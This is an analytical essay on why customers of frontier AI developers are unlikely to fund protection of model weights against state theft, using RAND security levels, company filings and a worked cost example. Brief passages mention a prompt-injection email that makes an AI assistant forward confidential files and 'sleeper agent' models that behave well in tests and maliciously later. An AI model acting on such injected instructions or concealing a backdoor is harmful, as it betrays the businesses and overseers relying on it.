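# Why Buyers of Frontier AI Do Not Pay for Protection Against State Theft of Model Weights

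## State-proof security and the buyers of frontier models

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and a few other companies train these models and sell access to them. Training produces a very large file of numbers, called the model weights, and anyone who copies that file can run the model. State-proof security means protection that could plausibly defeat a leading state's top-priority attempt to steal the file, though it does not guarantee this. Few customers appear to ask for such protection or to pay extra for it.

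### Why a state would want the weights

RAND (2024), a nonprofit American research organization, made the case for guarding weights in *Securing AI Model Weights*. The weights are the product of all the expensive inputs to training: computing power, data and engineers' improvements to the algorithms. RAND cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It put the cost of running a finished model at under half a cent per thousand tokens (words or pieces of words), so GPT-4's reported training bill would pay for more than 15 trillion tokens. A thief would still need hardware and the model's architecture, but RAND thought the thief might be able to work out the architecture from the weights.

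Those training cost figures are now old, and spending has grown since. Anthropic's compute and infrastructure expenses for the first nine months of 2026 were $14.4 billion higher than a year earlier, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026), though those expenses include serving customers as well as training.

States probably don't steal model weights mainly to save money. In *Security* (2025), a talk on data centers and model weights, Lisa Thiergart pointed out that a thief can remove the safety training that a developer adds before release, and that the developer loses all control over who uses the model and for what. The greatest concern in AI Lab Watch, a newsletter that tracks AI companies' safety practices, is models that greatly speed up AI research. If a rival can steal such a model at once, the developer has no lead that would give it time to be cautious.

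One reasonable objection is that China may have less and less to gain from stealing the weights of American models, since Chinese companies already publish the weights of strong models. Thiergart answered that the incentive shifts from theft to sabotage as the gap between the two countries closes, and that other states with strong cyber forces would still want the weights. The first point supports securing data centers in general, but it does less to show that theft of weights will stay valuable.

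### The five security levels

RAND built its scale from the attacker's side. Its researchers interviewed 32 experts, among them six government specialists in information security and eight senior security staff at frontier AI companies. They sorted cyber operations into five categories by resources and skill, listed the known ways of getting at weights, and asked the experts how feasible each attack was for each category of attacker. The five security levels, SL1 to SL5, follow those categories. A system at a given level can probably stop:

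- SL1: amateurs.
- SL2: professional hackers who attack opportunistically.
- SL3: cybercrime syndicates and insiders.
- SL4: standard operations by the leading state cyber services.
- SL5: top-priority operations by the most capable states.

The feasibility scores behind the scale are rough averages of expert opinion, and RAND describes its attacker categories as thresholds on a continuum. SL4 and SL5 differ largely in how much priority the attacking state gives to the theft. A company at SL4 could withstand a foreign intelligence service's ordinary operations and still lose its weights if that service's government made stealing them a high priority.

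### What SL5 would take

Thiergart co-leads the SL5 Task Force, a cross-industry group of about 40 people. Its goal in May 2025 was to give American laboratories the option of SL5 within three years, meaning that they could switch it on when they needed it. Her account of the work ahead ran from machines to people:

- Isolation could go as far as air-gapping, which means physically cutting the machines that hold the weights off from other networks. At the time of her talk some weights still sat on researchers' laptops.
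- The systems themselves would have to become radically simpler, because every added component gives an attacker another way in.
- Chips and other parts come from a worldwide supply chain. There is no time to move it to the United States, so engineers would need controls that work even when they cannot fully trust the parts.
- Companies would have to vet staff more strictly, secure their buildings, and treat the AI models as possible insider threats too.

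Frontier model weights fill terabytes of storage, which RAND noted makes an unauthorized copy easier to spot or block. But customers reach the model over the internet, through an application programming interface (API) that has to be available around the clock, and RAND warned that this limits how far a commercial company can isolate the model. Thiergart listed as an open question whether a company could serve a model at SL5 at all; the later SL5 standard and RAND's secure inference data center are attempts to answer it. Customers are therefore paying for constant online access that conflicts with state-proof security, and they apparently don't pay for the security.

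Neither Thiergart nor AI Lab Watch put a price on SL5, and both talked mostly about time and lost speed. Thiergart thought that the infrastructure had to be ready in one to two years, and that SL5, unlike the levels below it, would need industry and government to build it together. She doubted that the government's usual methods would transfer, because security clearances take too long for the AI industry and many of its technical staff are not US citizens. She also thought that splitting information into compartments, as secret programs do, would reduce productivity too much, and that frontier engineers do not want to move to a data center in the desert.

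AI Lab Watch likewise expected SL5 to be very costly, mainly because it would slow development. It concluded that a company that adopted SL5 alone would become less competitive, with the possible exception that it might become the US government's favored supplier. It cautioned that its view of the costs came from conversations with security people, not from a detailed estimate. Skeptics and advocates seem to agree on the direction of the effect, but its size is unknown.

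### Where the companies stand

No company publishes its RAND security level (SL). In the most-cited estimate, from May 30, 2025, Thiergart said that most frontier laboratories were finishing SL2 and moving solidly into SL3, that a few advanced ones might have begun parts of SL4, and that some were much lower. She presented this as her own estimate and said that nobody had stated it publicly. Her task force works with the industry, which gives her a better view than most outsiders have but also a cause to promote. The estimate is also well over a year old.

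The companies' own policies are firmer evidence, at least of their intentions. AI Lab Watch compared them before Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, and found that they aimed at SL3 or SL4 even for powerful future models. Google DeepMind recommended protection in line with SL4 only for the stage at which humans play little or no part in AI research. OpenAI did not specify which attackers its "High" standard should stop, and AI Lab Watch judged the standard to be about SL2 or slightly better. Anthropic was the most explicit about which attackers its current standard did not cover. These were state-sponsored programs that specifically target the company and some insiders who can request access to systems that process the weights. Anthropic had promised a standard against state-level thieves but had not yet specified it.

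All three companies also left themselves room to do less on security if competitors did less. AI Lab Watch observed that a developer cannot simply demonstrate its security level, even if it wants to, so a company that did more would struggle to prove it to rivals or buyers. That makes it hard to charge buyers extra for better security, since they can't check it.

### The public record of theft

RAND counted one known case, arguably two, in which the weights of one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. It cites a Meta language model that appeared online in 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral, whose chief executive confirmed the leak in January 2024. Neither leak is known to have been an act of espionage. The International AI Safety Report, an expert assessment backed by many governments, found no confirmed and publicly documented case of weight theft as of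 December 2025.

Little had changed by the autumn of 2026. Few cases of malicious actors stealing weights are known, according to Alper's *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, a Reuters report that the French site Boursorama carried in translation. The report covers letters dated September 30, 2026, from Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House select committee on China, to the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI. Khanna asked for data on every known attempt by China or another hostile actor to gain illegal access to their weights, and for an account of their defenses. He warned that a single theft by China could wipe out the American lead. The companies did not immediately respond to Reuters' requests for comment.

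Five months earlier, senators had sent identical letters with related questions to nine companies, according to Axios' *Senators interrogate AI firms on China safeguards* (2026). They asked about staff vetting, monitoring of insiders, and how many Chinese nationals had access to weights, with answers due by May 20. Thiergart recalled an earlier insider case, in which an engineer left Google with more than 500 documents on chip design. These were trade secrets but not weights. Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that states or insiders could obtain proprietary data, including information about its models, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Companies routinely list such risks before going public, so the warning is not evidence of a break-in.

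It is unclear how much reassurance a nearly empty record of thefts provides. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so a victim may never notice, and one that does may prefer to keep quiet. Khanna was asking for the information that could settle this question.

The companies do often report distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on the answers of a better one. Alper named Moonshot and DeepSeek among the Chinese companies that OpenAI and Anthropic accuse of it. Distillation copies some of a model's abilities without touching its weights, so SL5 would not prevent it. The copier may well be a paying customer. Anthropic estimated that 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers who were breaking its terms of service, a group likely to include other AI laboratories, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026). On the $33.24 billion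 that Anthropic took in over nine months, that would be roughly $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion.

### Who buys frontier models

Anthropic offers the best view of the market, because it is preparing to sell shares to the public and has had to open its books. Financial Express drew on Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission on November 2, 2026, so these numbers do not rest on unnamed sources:

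| Anthropic, as of September 30, 2026 | |
|---|---|
| Revenue, third quarter | $16.96 billion |
| Revenue, second quarter | $11.56 billion |
| Revenue, first nine months | $33.24 billion |
| Operating loss, third quarter | $567 million |
| Customers worth at least $100,000 over 12 months | more than 11,900 |
| Customers worth at least $1 million | more than 1,900 |
| Customers worth at least $10 million | around 250 |

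Businesses build a model into their own software through the API or pay for finished applications such as coding assistants. In the third quarter, more than half of Anthropic's customers in the $100,000 class did both. If any commercial buyer has enough leverage to negotiate over security, it is one of the 250 or so largest. Consumers use chatbots for free or by subscription, and no individual consumer has bargaining power. Government agencies can buy the same online service as everyone else or have a copy of the model in an enclave, a separately secured environment such as a classified network. Anthropic's customer counts group buyers by spending, not type, so they do not show how much of the revenue comes from government.

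The fourth user is the laboratory itself. Claude, Anthropic's model, wrote more than 90% of the contributions to the company's codebase in September 2026. Internal use brings in no revenue and has no outside customer who could demand stronger security. Yet it is where a model would speed up AI research, and where the delays caused by SL5 would hurt most.

A good part of the wider market has no use for weight security. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) reported that 60% of American requests through OpenRouter, a service that passes queries on to different models, went to open-weight models in August 2026, most of them Chinese. Anyone can download those weights, so there is nothing to steal. OpenRouter is only one channel and may not be typical. Still, American models can cost up to 30 times more per token than Chinese ones through an API, and an American seller that added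 the cost of SL5 to its prices would widen that gap. Anthropic could not easily absorb the cost either, because it made an operating loss in its best quarter for sales.

### What counts as demand

Demand here means willingness to pay, which is the most a buyer would give to reduce the chance that someone steals the weights. If a buyer would lose *L* in a theft, and better security cuts the yearly chance of theft by Δ*p*, a buyer who weighs only expected losses would pay up to Δ*p* × *L* a year. In a hypothetical case, such a company that would lose $100,000 would pay at most $15,000 a year for an upgrade that lowers the chance from 20% to 5%. Customers can finance the upgrade only if the maximum amounts they would pay add up to at least its cost, including the cost of slower research.

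Approval in a poll is weak evidence of demand for security, because someone who agrees that AI companies should keep their weights from foreign spies gives up nothing by agreeing. The letters from Congress show real concern, but they don't commit anyone to buying a more secure model. Better evidence would be a customer who pays more for a more secure model, accepts an older or slower one, or leaves a supplier whose security falls short.

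Anthropic's sales are weak evidence against demand for state-proof security. Its revenue soared while its published standard left targeted state attacks out of scope, but Thiergart estimated that no laboratory was near SL5, so a customer who wanted that level of security could not have bought it from another laboratory.

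## Who bears the loss when a state steals model weights

When a state copies a frontier model's weights, the developer still has the original file. The service runs as before, and a company that uses the model to answer emails notices no difference. Businesses usually fear a breach at a supplier because their own data might leak. But the weights are a separate file from customers' prompts, documents and payment details, so a thief can take only the weights. A thief who gets that far might well take customer data too, but a customer who worries about this wants protection for the data, which better security for the weights provides only indirectly.

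The theft may even save the customer money. A state could give the weights to a domestic company, which could sell nearly the same model for less because it didn't pay to train it. No case with stolen weights is known, but distillation can have a similar effect. In *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals*, Townsend (2026) reported a claim by the security company Xint that a flaw in how OpenAI condenses long sessions let researchers move reasoning traces, the records of a model's intermediate steps, from one model to another. This could make it cheaper to distill a rival.

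Any price cut would probably be small at first, because the thief still has to pay to run the model. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) argues that if models come to do much more of their computing at the time of use, running a stolen model at scale would cost far more than training it did. Chips are a further constraint. Liang Wenfeng, the head of DeepSeek, told investors that he needed 200,000 of Huawei's 950 chips to train a frontier model and could get only 16,000, according to Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls*. A company that short of chips would also struggle to serve many foreign customers. Over several years customers might also lose out, since a developer with less revenue has less to spend on its next model, but few of them would trace a slightly worse model in 2029 to a theft in 2026.

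### The developer's loss

The developer loses exclusive control of the model. The money it spent on training is gone either way, so the theft's added harm is the loss of future sales to customers who switch to the thief's version, the loss of part of its lead over rivals, and the cost of investigation and repairs. These losses give it a real incentive to guard the weights. In an early interview for VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*, Anthropic's security chief, Jason Clinton, said he spent almost half his time protecting them.

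Some people conclude from this that the market already provides enough security. They argue that developers want to protect their intellectual property and reputations, and have the money and experts to do it. Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), who described this argument in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, doubted that these incentives would be enough against highly capable states, for much the same competitive reasons that AI Lab Watch gave.

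The size of the developer's loss is uncertain, partly because models become outdated quickly. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* cites an estimate that the cost of training a model of GPT-4's ability falls about fourfold each year. At that rate, a rival could reproduce a $1 billion model for $250 million after one year and for about $60 million after two. Sella Nevo, who directs RAND's Meselson Center and co-wrote its report on model weights, agreed in an interview that this matters for economic competition (Rodriguez and Harris 2024, *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*). But he thought a theft might still put the thief years ahead of where it would otherwise have been.

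The theft from F5, a networking and security company in Seattle, gives some idea of how much a supplier suffers. In October 2025 F5 disclosed that state hackers had been inside its systems for a long time. They had stolen parts of the source code for BIG-IP, its widely used networking product, and details of 44 flaws it had not yet made public. People familiar with the matter blamed hackers backed by China, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chinese Hackers Blamed for Severe Breach at US Cyber Firm F5* (2025).

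F5 then forecast that its revenue would grow by 0% to 4% in fiscal 2026, when analysts had expected about 9%. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the company expected to lose new contracts more than renewals. By its third-quarter results in 2026, F5 had raised the forecast to between 9% and 10%. So it apparently lost little revenue, even though the theft was public and had created urgent work for its customers. But growth might have been higher without the breach, and the thief didn't start a rival company, as a thief of model weights might. An undetected theft of weights, however, would not damage the developer's reputation.

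### The loss to everyone else

In an essay for the American think tank IFP, Nevo argues that security is weak because AI companies experience only a fraction of the harm that a compromise could cause. In his example, a foreign adversary plants backdoors, or hidden ways in, for use in a future war, and the company's profits are unaffected during peacetime. His example is sabotage, but the same reasoning applies to theft. If a state uses a stolen model to attack a power grid, the damage falls on the utility and its customers, most of whom never bought anything from the developer.

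The harm to outsiders may also last longer than the harm to the developer, because a better model a few months later does not make the stolen one harmless. Nevo was most concerned about someone using a stolen model to do something terrible, such as making a biological weapon. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that thieves would not face the reputational, legal and commercial pressures that push developers to deploy their models safely.

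The theft of model weights could harm organizations that were never the developer's customers. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (December 2026), which relays a Financial Times story, US officials revealed that OpenAI and Anthropic had developed software that can break certain encryption standards. Banks, communications networks and national security agencies rely on those standards, so a thief who gained the same ability along with the weights could threaten all of them. The US National Security Agency also warned that adversaries were already collecting encrypted information in the hope of reading it later.

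Two considerations lower the estimate of outside harm. Sytsma (2026), in *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, points out that once a developer has demonstrated a frontier capability, the cost of reproducing it tends to fall and more actors want it. The theft therefore brings forward some harm that would have happened anyway. A shortage of chips also limits what the thief can do, though an intelligence service with a few targets needs far fewer chips than a company with millions of users.

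Courts could make the developer pay for harm to others only up to what the company is worth. Baker (2026), in *AI Safety Is Underfunded by Design*, quotes the policy writer Dean Ball on a cyberattack that does $5 trillion of damage with a model from Anthropic, which Ball valued at $800 billion. A lawsuit on that scale would bankrupt the company long before it had paid in full, so damage beyond the company's worth gives it no further reason to take care. Baker accepts the structure of this argument but thinks Ball's phrase "little incentive" is too strong. Ball was discussing a model that the company had released. After a theft, the victims would also have to explain why the developer should pay for what a foreign state did with stolen property.

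### A worked example

A risk-neutral buyer would pay at most Δ*p* × *L* a year for protection, where *L* is the buyer's own loss and includes harm to other people only if the buyer cares about it. A risk-averse buyer would pay somewhat more, as people do for insurance, but the difference is tiny when the loss is small compared with the buyer's business.

In this invented example, a security program costs $2 billion a year and reduces the yearly chance of theft from 10% to 1%. Each party's expected yearly loss therefore falls by 9% of what it would lose in a theft.

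| Who loses (invented figures) | Loss in a theft | Yearly benefit of the program |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | $5 billion | $450 million |
| 100,000 business customers, $5,000 each | $500 million | $45 million |
| Everyone else | $50 billion | $4.5 billion |
| Total | $55.5 billion | about $5 billion |

The program is worthwhile for society, which gets about $5 billion of benefit for $2 billion, but not for the developer and its customers, whose combined benefit is $495 million. Each customer would pay at most $450 a year. For the developer to break even, customers would have to contribute the $1.55 billion that its own benefit doesn't cover, or $15,500 each per year. A customer would pay that much only if a theft cost it about $172,000, which is 34 times the assumed loss.

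Only a drastic change in customers' losses would alter this result, but a fairly modest change in the developer's loss would be enough. If a theft cost the developer $21.7 billion instead of $5 billion, the program would pay for itself without outside money. The larger figure is less than 3% of the $800 billion at which Ball valued Anthropic. An externality doesn't prove that there is too little security, because if the developer has enough of its own at stake, everyone else gets the protection for free. F5's quick recovery suggests that the loss would be modest, but it might be far larger if the theft ended a developer's lead in automating AI research. The argument that customers won't pay for state-proof security is therefore much stronger than the argument that developers won't.

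For society, the program would still break even if the loss to everyone else were as low as $16.7 billion, a third of the assumed figure. The cost estimate leaves less room for error, because the $2 billion covers only the program itself and not any delay to research. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, raised this problem in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*. American companies have only a limited lead over their Chinese competitors, so a security measure that slowed their research by, say, half could lose them the lead it was meant to protect. In the example, the whole gain would disappear if delays cost society more than about $3 billion a year, which is about 16 days of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026.

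### Free-riding and partial protection

Even if each customer would lose $172,000, making the program worth $15,500 a year to each, they still might not pay, because they all use the same weights. The developer can't protect the file for customers who contribute and leave it exposed for those who don't. Each customer therefore does better to keep its $15,500, since it gets the protection for free if the other 99,999 pay, and its payment alone accomplishes nothing if they don't.

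A developer could try to fund protection by raising its price for every customer. This can work if a theft would endanger only the businesses that run on the stolen model, because a customer that wants the model then has to pay for its security too. But if the danger comes from what the thief does with the model, a customer can switch to a cheaper supplier and still benefit when the first developer keeps its weights safe.

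Price competition further weakens the incentive to invest in security. *A Model of Information Security and Competition* (de Cornière and Taylor, 2024) studies firms whose customers suffer when hackers attack. In the model, large firms are more attractive targets, which gives customers some reason to avoid them, so firms gain less from cutting prices to grow. Better security reduces this disadvantage of size, so firms compete harder on price. De Cornière and Taylor conclude that firms that compete on price always provide too little security. The shortfall is probably larger among frontier developers, because most of their customers would not suffer directly from a theft of weights.

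The other obstacle is that half the money may buy much less than half the protection, since a thief needs only one way in. If $1 billion a year pays for staff vetting and better software but leaves the supply of chips unguarded, a state that has made the theft a top priority can get in through the chips. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) estimated that AI companies could reach SL3 within about a year and SL4 within two to three years through private investment. It estimated that SL5 would take at least five years and need active support from national security agencies, because private firms can't supply services such as counterintelligence themselves. It also argued that each added layer of protection costs much more than the last, while much of the benefit goes to society. Nevo was one of the paper's senior authors, and three of its authors work for Irregular,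 which sells security assessments to AI companies, so the paper isn't independent support for his argument.

Nevo warned against fatalism, telling Rodriguez and Harris that better security reduces the number of organizations that could succeed in an attack, even though perfect security doesn't exist. A partial program is therefore worth something against criminals and weaker states, but it may be worth almost nothing to a buyer worried only about the most capable state. Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied security at OpenAI and Anthropic, said that neither company was even fully at SL3, according to Free Press Journal. The first few hundred million dollars from customers would go toward defenses that a leading state could still defeat.

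### When a theft does hurt the customer

Some customers have their own weights to lose. A business can pay a developer to fine-tune a model, which means training it further on the business's own examples, and the resulting weights may reveal the business's secrets. SecurityWeek gave the example of a model that detects financial fraud. A thief who has its weights can work out how to avoid detection. A bank that used such a model would bear that loss, and it couldn't rely on other customers to pay for protection, because nobody else uses those weights. This is the clearest case in which a customer should be willing to pay. However, the bank only needs protection for its own model, which is a smaller job than protecting everything the developer has. It could also keep the model on its own machines, or use a small model that isn't a frontier model.

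A thief could also use the developer's general model to prepare attacks on the businesses that rely on it. The developer can log and block queries sent through its API, but someone with the weights can make millions of attempts in private and calculate which changes to an input make a harmful answer more likely. The thief might then write an email with hidden instructions that make a company's AI assistant forward confidential files. Attackers can already develop such tricks on open-weight models, and these sometimes work on closed models too, so the theft adds to an existing danger.

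F5's customers faced the closest real equivalent, since the thief could have used the stolen details of flaws in F5's software to break into their networks. According to CyberScoop's *F5 asserts limited impact from prolonged nation-state attack on its systems*, F5 helped thousands of customers install critical updates, and one technology provider updated 814 devices within six hours. The theft therefore did burden customers, mainly by taking up staff time. Outside experts found no evidence that attackers had exploited flaws in F5's critical software. F5's chief executive also said that most customers whose configuration data was stolen were not concerned about it, though he was speaking to investors and had good reason to reassure them. An AI developer's customer might suffer as little harm if it could move to a newer model, but it would be worse off if the same attack worked on that model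 too.

Tampering differs from theft because the customer keeps using the altered product. In the SolarWinds attack, which began in 2019, hackers linked to Russia's foreign intelligence service put a backdoor into updates for a widely used network management program. Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris that 18,000 organizations received the backdoor, and that the attackers chose more than 200 of them for further intrusion and had about 14 months of undetected access. Similarly, SecurityWeek noted that altered model weights could disrupt a manufacturer's production. *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models Is a National Security Priority*, a column in The Cipher Brief, pointed to "sleeper agent" models, which researchers trained to behave well in tests and maliciously later, and warned that China could use the same methods against systems meant for defense or critical infrastructure.

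Customers therefore have a much better reason to pay for protection against tampering than against theft. Some measures protect against both, such as giving fewer employees access to the weights and checking the software supply chain. But limiting how much data can leave a data center only makes a file of several terabytes harder to copy. It doesn't stop an intruder from changing the file in place. Demand for untampered models could fund some of the security required for SL5, but customers could get what they want without paying for the rest.

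The last exception is a customer that the thief already wants to attack, such as a defense contractor, a bank or a power company. For these customers the break-even loss of $172,000 is not outlandish. The SolarWinds attackers singled out about 1 in 90 of the organizations they could reach. If the same share of the 100,000 customers in the invented example bore all the customers' losses, about 1,100 customers would each have to lose around $15.5 million for the program to break even. A serious attack on a large company can cost that much. But only the damage that the stolen model adds would count, and a capable state can do a great deal of harm without it. These 1,100 customers would each have to pay about $1.4 million a year, and they would still be tempted to free-ride. A power company that has never bought the model pays nothing and is just as exposed to an attack that uses it.

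## What business and consumer buyers ask for and pay for

Businesses routinely check an AI supplier's security before they buy. A security team sends a questionnaire or reads the supplier's prepared documents, and lawyers review the contract. OpenAI's *Trust Portal* lets buyers start a security review and download sensitive documents, and Anthropic offers material for customers' security, legal and procurement teams. Nearly all of these checks and documents concern the customer's own data. Some of the measures that protect this data also help protect the model weights, but a few make the weights harder to protect.

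### The security review

A listing on Slack, the workplace messaging service, for an app that uses OpenAI's models illustrates the questions buyers ask. Its standard fields cover which other companies handle the data, which language model the app uses, how long the data is kept, how the app separates one customer's data from another's, and where the data is processed. These questions all concern what happens to the customer's data.

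Many businesses also deal with the laboratory only indirectly, because they buy an application that another company has built on a frontier model. They review that company and consider the laboratory only as its supplier.

Buyers can't inspect a supplier's systems, so they rely heavily on audits. The usual one in the United States is SOC 2, in which an accounting firm examines a company's controls, meaning its safeguards and the rules staff must follow. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on a single date, and a Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period of months. A clean report applies only to the system that the company submitted to the auditor. AI laboratories generally give these reports only to buyers who request them, but METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, has published its own. METR's *System and Organization Controls Report* (2025) covers the security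 controls of a single software platform as of August 1, 2025, and combines the auditor's opinion with METR's description of the platform.

For OpenAI, that system is the API and the business versions of ChatGPT, according to the company's *Security & privacy*. The SOC 2 Type 2 examination covered security, availability, confidentiality and privacy, which are four of the standard's five categories. The fifth, processing integrity, concerns whether a system does its work completely and accurately. A buyer worried about a tampered model might want that too, although the security category also deals with unauthorized changes. OpenAI's certificate under ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security, has a similar scope. Anthropic has SOC 2 reports of both types and an ISO 27001 certificate for its commercial products.

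These audits probably help protect the weights, because a model that answers customers' requests has to run within the service, and stricter logins and fewer people with access make theft harder. But OpenAI defines the audits' scope by product, so buyers get no assurance about the machines it uses to train its next model or to run unreleased models, which might be the most valuable ones to steal.

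SOC 2 also does not grade security by which attackers it could stop, as RAND's levels do. The auditor checks that controls meet general criteria and work as the company describes. OpenAI and Anthropic both have Type 2 reports, yet Brianna Rosen, the former White House official, said that neither company was fully at SL3. If she is right, a laboratory can pass the main check that businesses make even if a leading state could defeat its security.

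Businesses ask for data protection partly because the law requires it. A hospital that sends patient records to a supplier needs a special agreement under HIPAA, the American health privacy law, and a company with European customers has to follow the EU's data protection rules. OpenAI's *Business data privacy, security, and compliance* advertises help with both. These laws give the hospital or company a reason to care about harm that would otherwise fall mostly on the people whose data it holds, but they don't give it a reason to ask how a laboratory protects its model weights.

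### What the contract protects

Anthropic's *Commercial Terms* let customers keep all rights to their inputs and own the outputs, and bar Anthropic from training its models on either. OpenAI doesn't train on business customers' data by default. Anthropic's terms for sales through the US government's purchasing schedule also require it to treat a customer's content as that customer's confidential information.

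OpenAI sets out its security duties in a three-page annex to its services agreement. The version numbered 111124, apparently from November 2024, covers everything from login rules to guards at the door. Among other things, OpenAI promises:

- multi-factor login to its identity system, and access to the service only for employees whose jobs require it;
- limits on portable storage devices;
- penetration tests, in which experts try to break in, at least once a year;
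- background checks, where the law allows, on staff who can see customer data or who support the service.

The annex never mentions model weights. Most of its promises concern customer data or "the Services", and a few cover OpenAI's offices and computers. Several of these measures would still hinder someone trying to steal the weights, particularly an employee with a USB drive. But the annex doesn't commit OpenAI to isolating the machines that hold the weights, or to controls that would work even if OpenAI couldn't trust its hardware. Thiergart's account of SL5 includes both. OpenAI may be working on such measures anyway, but the annex gives customers no grounds to complain if it isn't.

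In the annex, OpenAI also promises to notify a customer when it becomes aware of a breach of personal data. This promise doesn't cover a theft of weights alone, though laws or other agreements might require OpenAI to disclose one. Customers who never hear about a theft can't switch suppliers in response.

OpenAI's contracts protect the model from customers. The *Business Terms* state that OpenAI owns the service and forbid customers to take its software apart, and the services agreement bans reverse engineering any part of the systems behind the service. OpenAI has no matching duty to customers to keep the model from anyone else.

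A large customer can negotiate for more than the standard terms. Redress Compliance's guide *OpenAI enterprise data privacy terms* (2026) recommends nine clauses to add to an OpenAI order. The gaps it identifies in the default terms range from how long OpenAI keeps data to whether OpenAI deletes it when the contract ends. Redress Compliance is a consultancy that sells large companies advice on negotiating software contracts, so it has an interest in finding gaps. Nobody would expect a data privacy guide to cover model weights.

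Standard documents are good evidence of what most customers want, or at least of what the laboratories think they want, but much weaker evidence of what Anthropic's 250 or so largest customers want. A bank or a power company in that group could have asked for better protection of the weights in a private negotiation.

### The extra protection that businesses can choose

Customers can also choose among several stronger protections, some of which only qualify for certain accounts. Their effects on the weights differ a good deal:

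| Protection | What it does for the customer | Effect on the developer's weights |
|---|---|---|
| No training on customer data | Keeps business secrets out of future models | None |
| Zero data retention | Leaves no stored prompts or answers to leak | No direct effect, but fewer records of suspicious use |
| Data residency | Keeps data in a chosen country or region | None for storage, but local processing needs a local copy |
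| Customer-held encryption keys | Gives the customer control over access to its stored data | None |
| Private deployment | Keeps data within an environment that the customer trusts | Often adds a copy of the weights |
| Confidential computing | Hides data from whoever runs the machine | Can protect the weights too |

Data residency is the clearest case of a customer's security requirement making the weights less secure. OpenAI lets eligible business customers store their content in any of ten countries or regions, including Japan, India and the United Arab Emirates. Storage alone doesn't require a local copy of the model. But OpenAI also lets some customers have their requests processed in the United States or Europe, which requires a copy of the weights there. RAND recommended keeping all copies on a small number of closely monitored systems. A customer who insists on local processing is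 unintentionally asking for the opposite, although a large laboratory would probably have servers in Europe anyway to shorten delays.

A bank can hold the encryption key to its own stored conversations because nobody else needs to read them. A developer can't extend this protection to the model's weights, because every customer's requests depend on the same weights and so no single customer can hold the key.

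Zero data retention has led to new security engineering. A developer that discards every prompt can't later check for signs of an attack or of a customer distilling its model. *OpenAI Wants Enterprises to Trust Its Frontier Models With Sensitive Customer Data* (Willing, 2026) reported that OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing in August 2026, a system meant to watch for risky activity without keeping what the customer wrote. OpenAI evidently thought business customers wanted privacy enough to justify building it. This is evidence that buyers can get a laboratory to invest in security, although this investment was to protect the buyers' own data.

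Private deployment can mean using a model through a cloud provider that the business already trusts with its data. Anthropic sells some of its services, including Claude, through other companies' cloud platforms, according to its *Service Specific Terms*. If the provider runs the model, its machines hold another copy of the weights, which gives a thief another target. That copy could be the safest one if the provider has better security than the laboratory.

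Under the same terms, Anthropic treats the examples a customer supplies for fine-tuning as the customer's content, and the training has to be solely for that customer's use. The bank with its own fraud-detection model therefore has contractual protection for its examples.

Confidential computing is the most promising overlap between what customers want and what protects the weights. The processor keeps data encrypted in memory while working on it, so even the machine's operator can't easily read it. It can also provide cryptographic evidence of which software it is running before anyone sends it a secret. Customers can use this to hide prompts from the laboratory's staff or a cloud provider, and the laboratory can use it to release the key to the weights only to machines running approved software. RAND recommended confidential computing for protecting weights, so customers who paid for it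 could help finance a measure the developer needs.

A developer could set up confidential computing hardware to protect customers' data but not model weights, and the customers who paid for it would still get what they wanted. Confidential computing also moves trust to the chip, which brings back the supply chain problem. It could therefore make up part of SL5, but it wouldn't replace the rest.

### Could cautious businesses start a race to the top?

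The case for relying on business customers comes from Gertz and Kilcrease's *Who Will Make Money on AI?*, a discussion paper that the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published in May 2026. They did extensive desk research and conducted dozens of confidential interviews in the San Francisco Bay Area, Washington and the United Arab Emirates. Their interviewees included chip makers, AI developers, businesses that use AI, investors, safety experts and government officials. They describe plausible futures for the AI market and don't claim to prove that one kind of market causes better security. They don't count how many buyers asked for a particular protection, so their conclusions about buyers are informed judgments.

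Gertz and Kilcrease expect established businesses, which must comply with regulations, to be cautious about AI. A power company whose AI system disrupted an essential service would damage its reputation and might face lawsuits. Such buyers want to understand how a model works before they let it make decisions, and their IT and security departments will watch how it behaves. Investors and laboratory employees told the researchers that businesses would probably become the largest source of revenue. If so, developers would compete to show that their models are reliable and that people can understand why they act as they do, which Gertz and Kilcrease describe as a possible "race to the top".

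Their paper considers three American interests: limiting misuse of AI, keeping AI systems reliable and under control, and staying ahead of rivals such as China. They expect the race to bring some benefit for safe use and reliable behavior, but they don't claim that business customers would help preserve the American lead, which a theft by China would most directly threaten. Weight theft could also lead to misuse, but making a model more reliable doesn't make it harder to steal and, if anything, makes it more worth stealing.

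The argument doesn't extend easily to weight theft because buyers are cautious about risks to themselves, and a theft would do most of them little harm. Legal duties also give them little reason to worry about theft, since the power company might be liable for a failure on its own network but is unlikely to be liable for an attack that someone else carried out with a stolen model.

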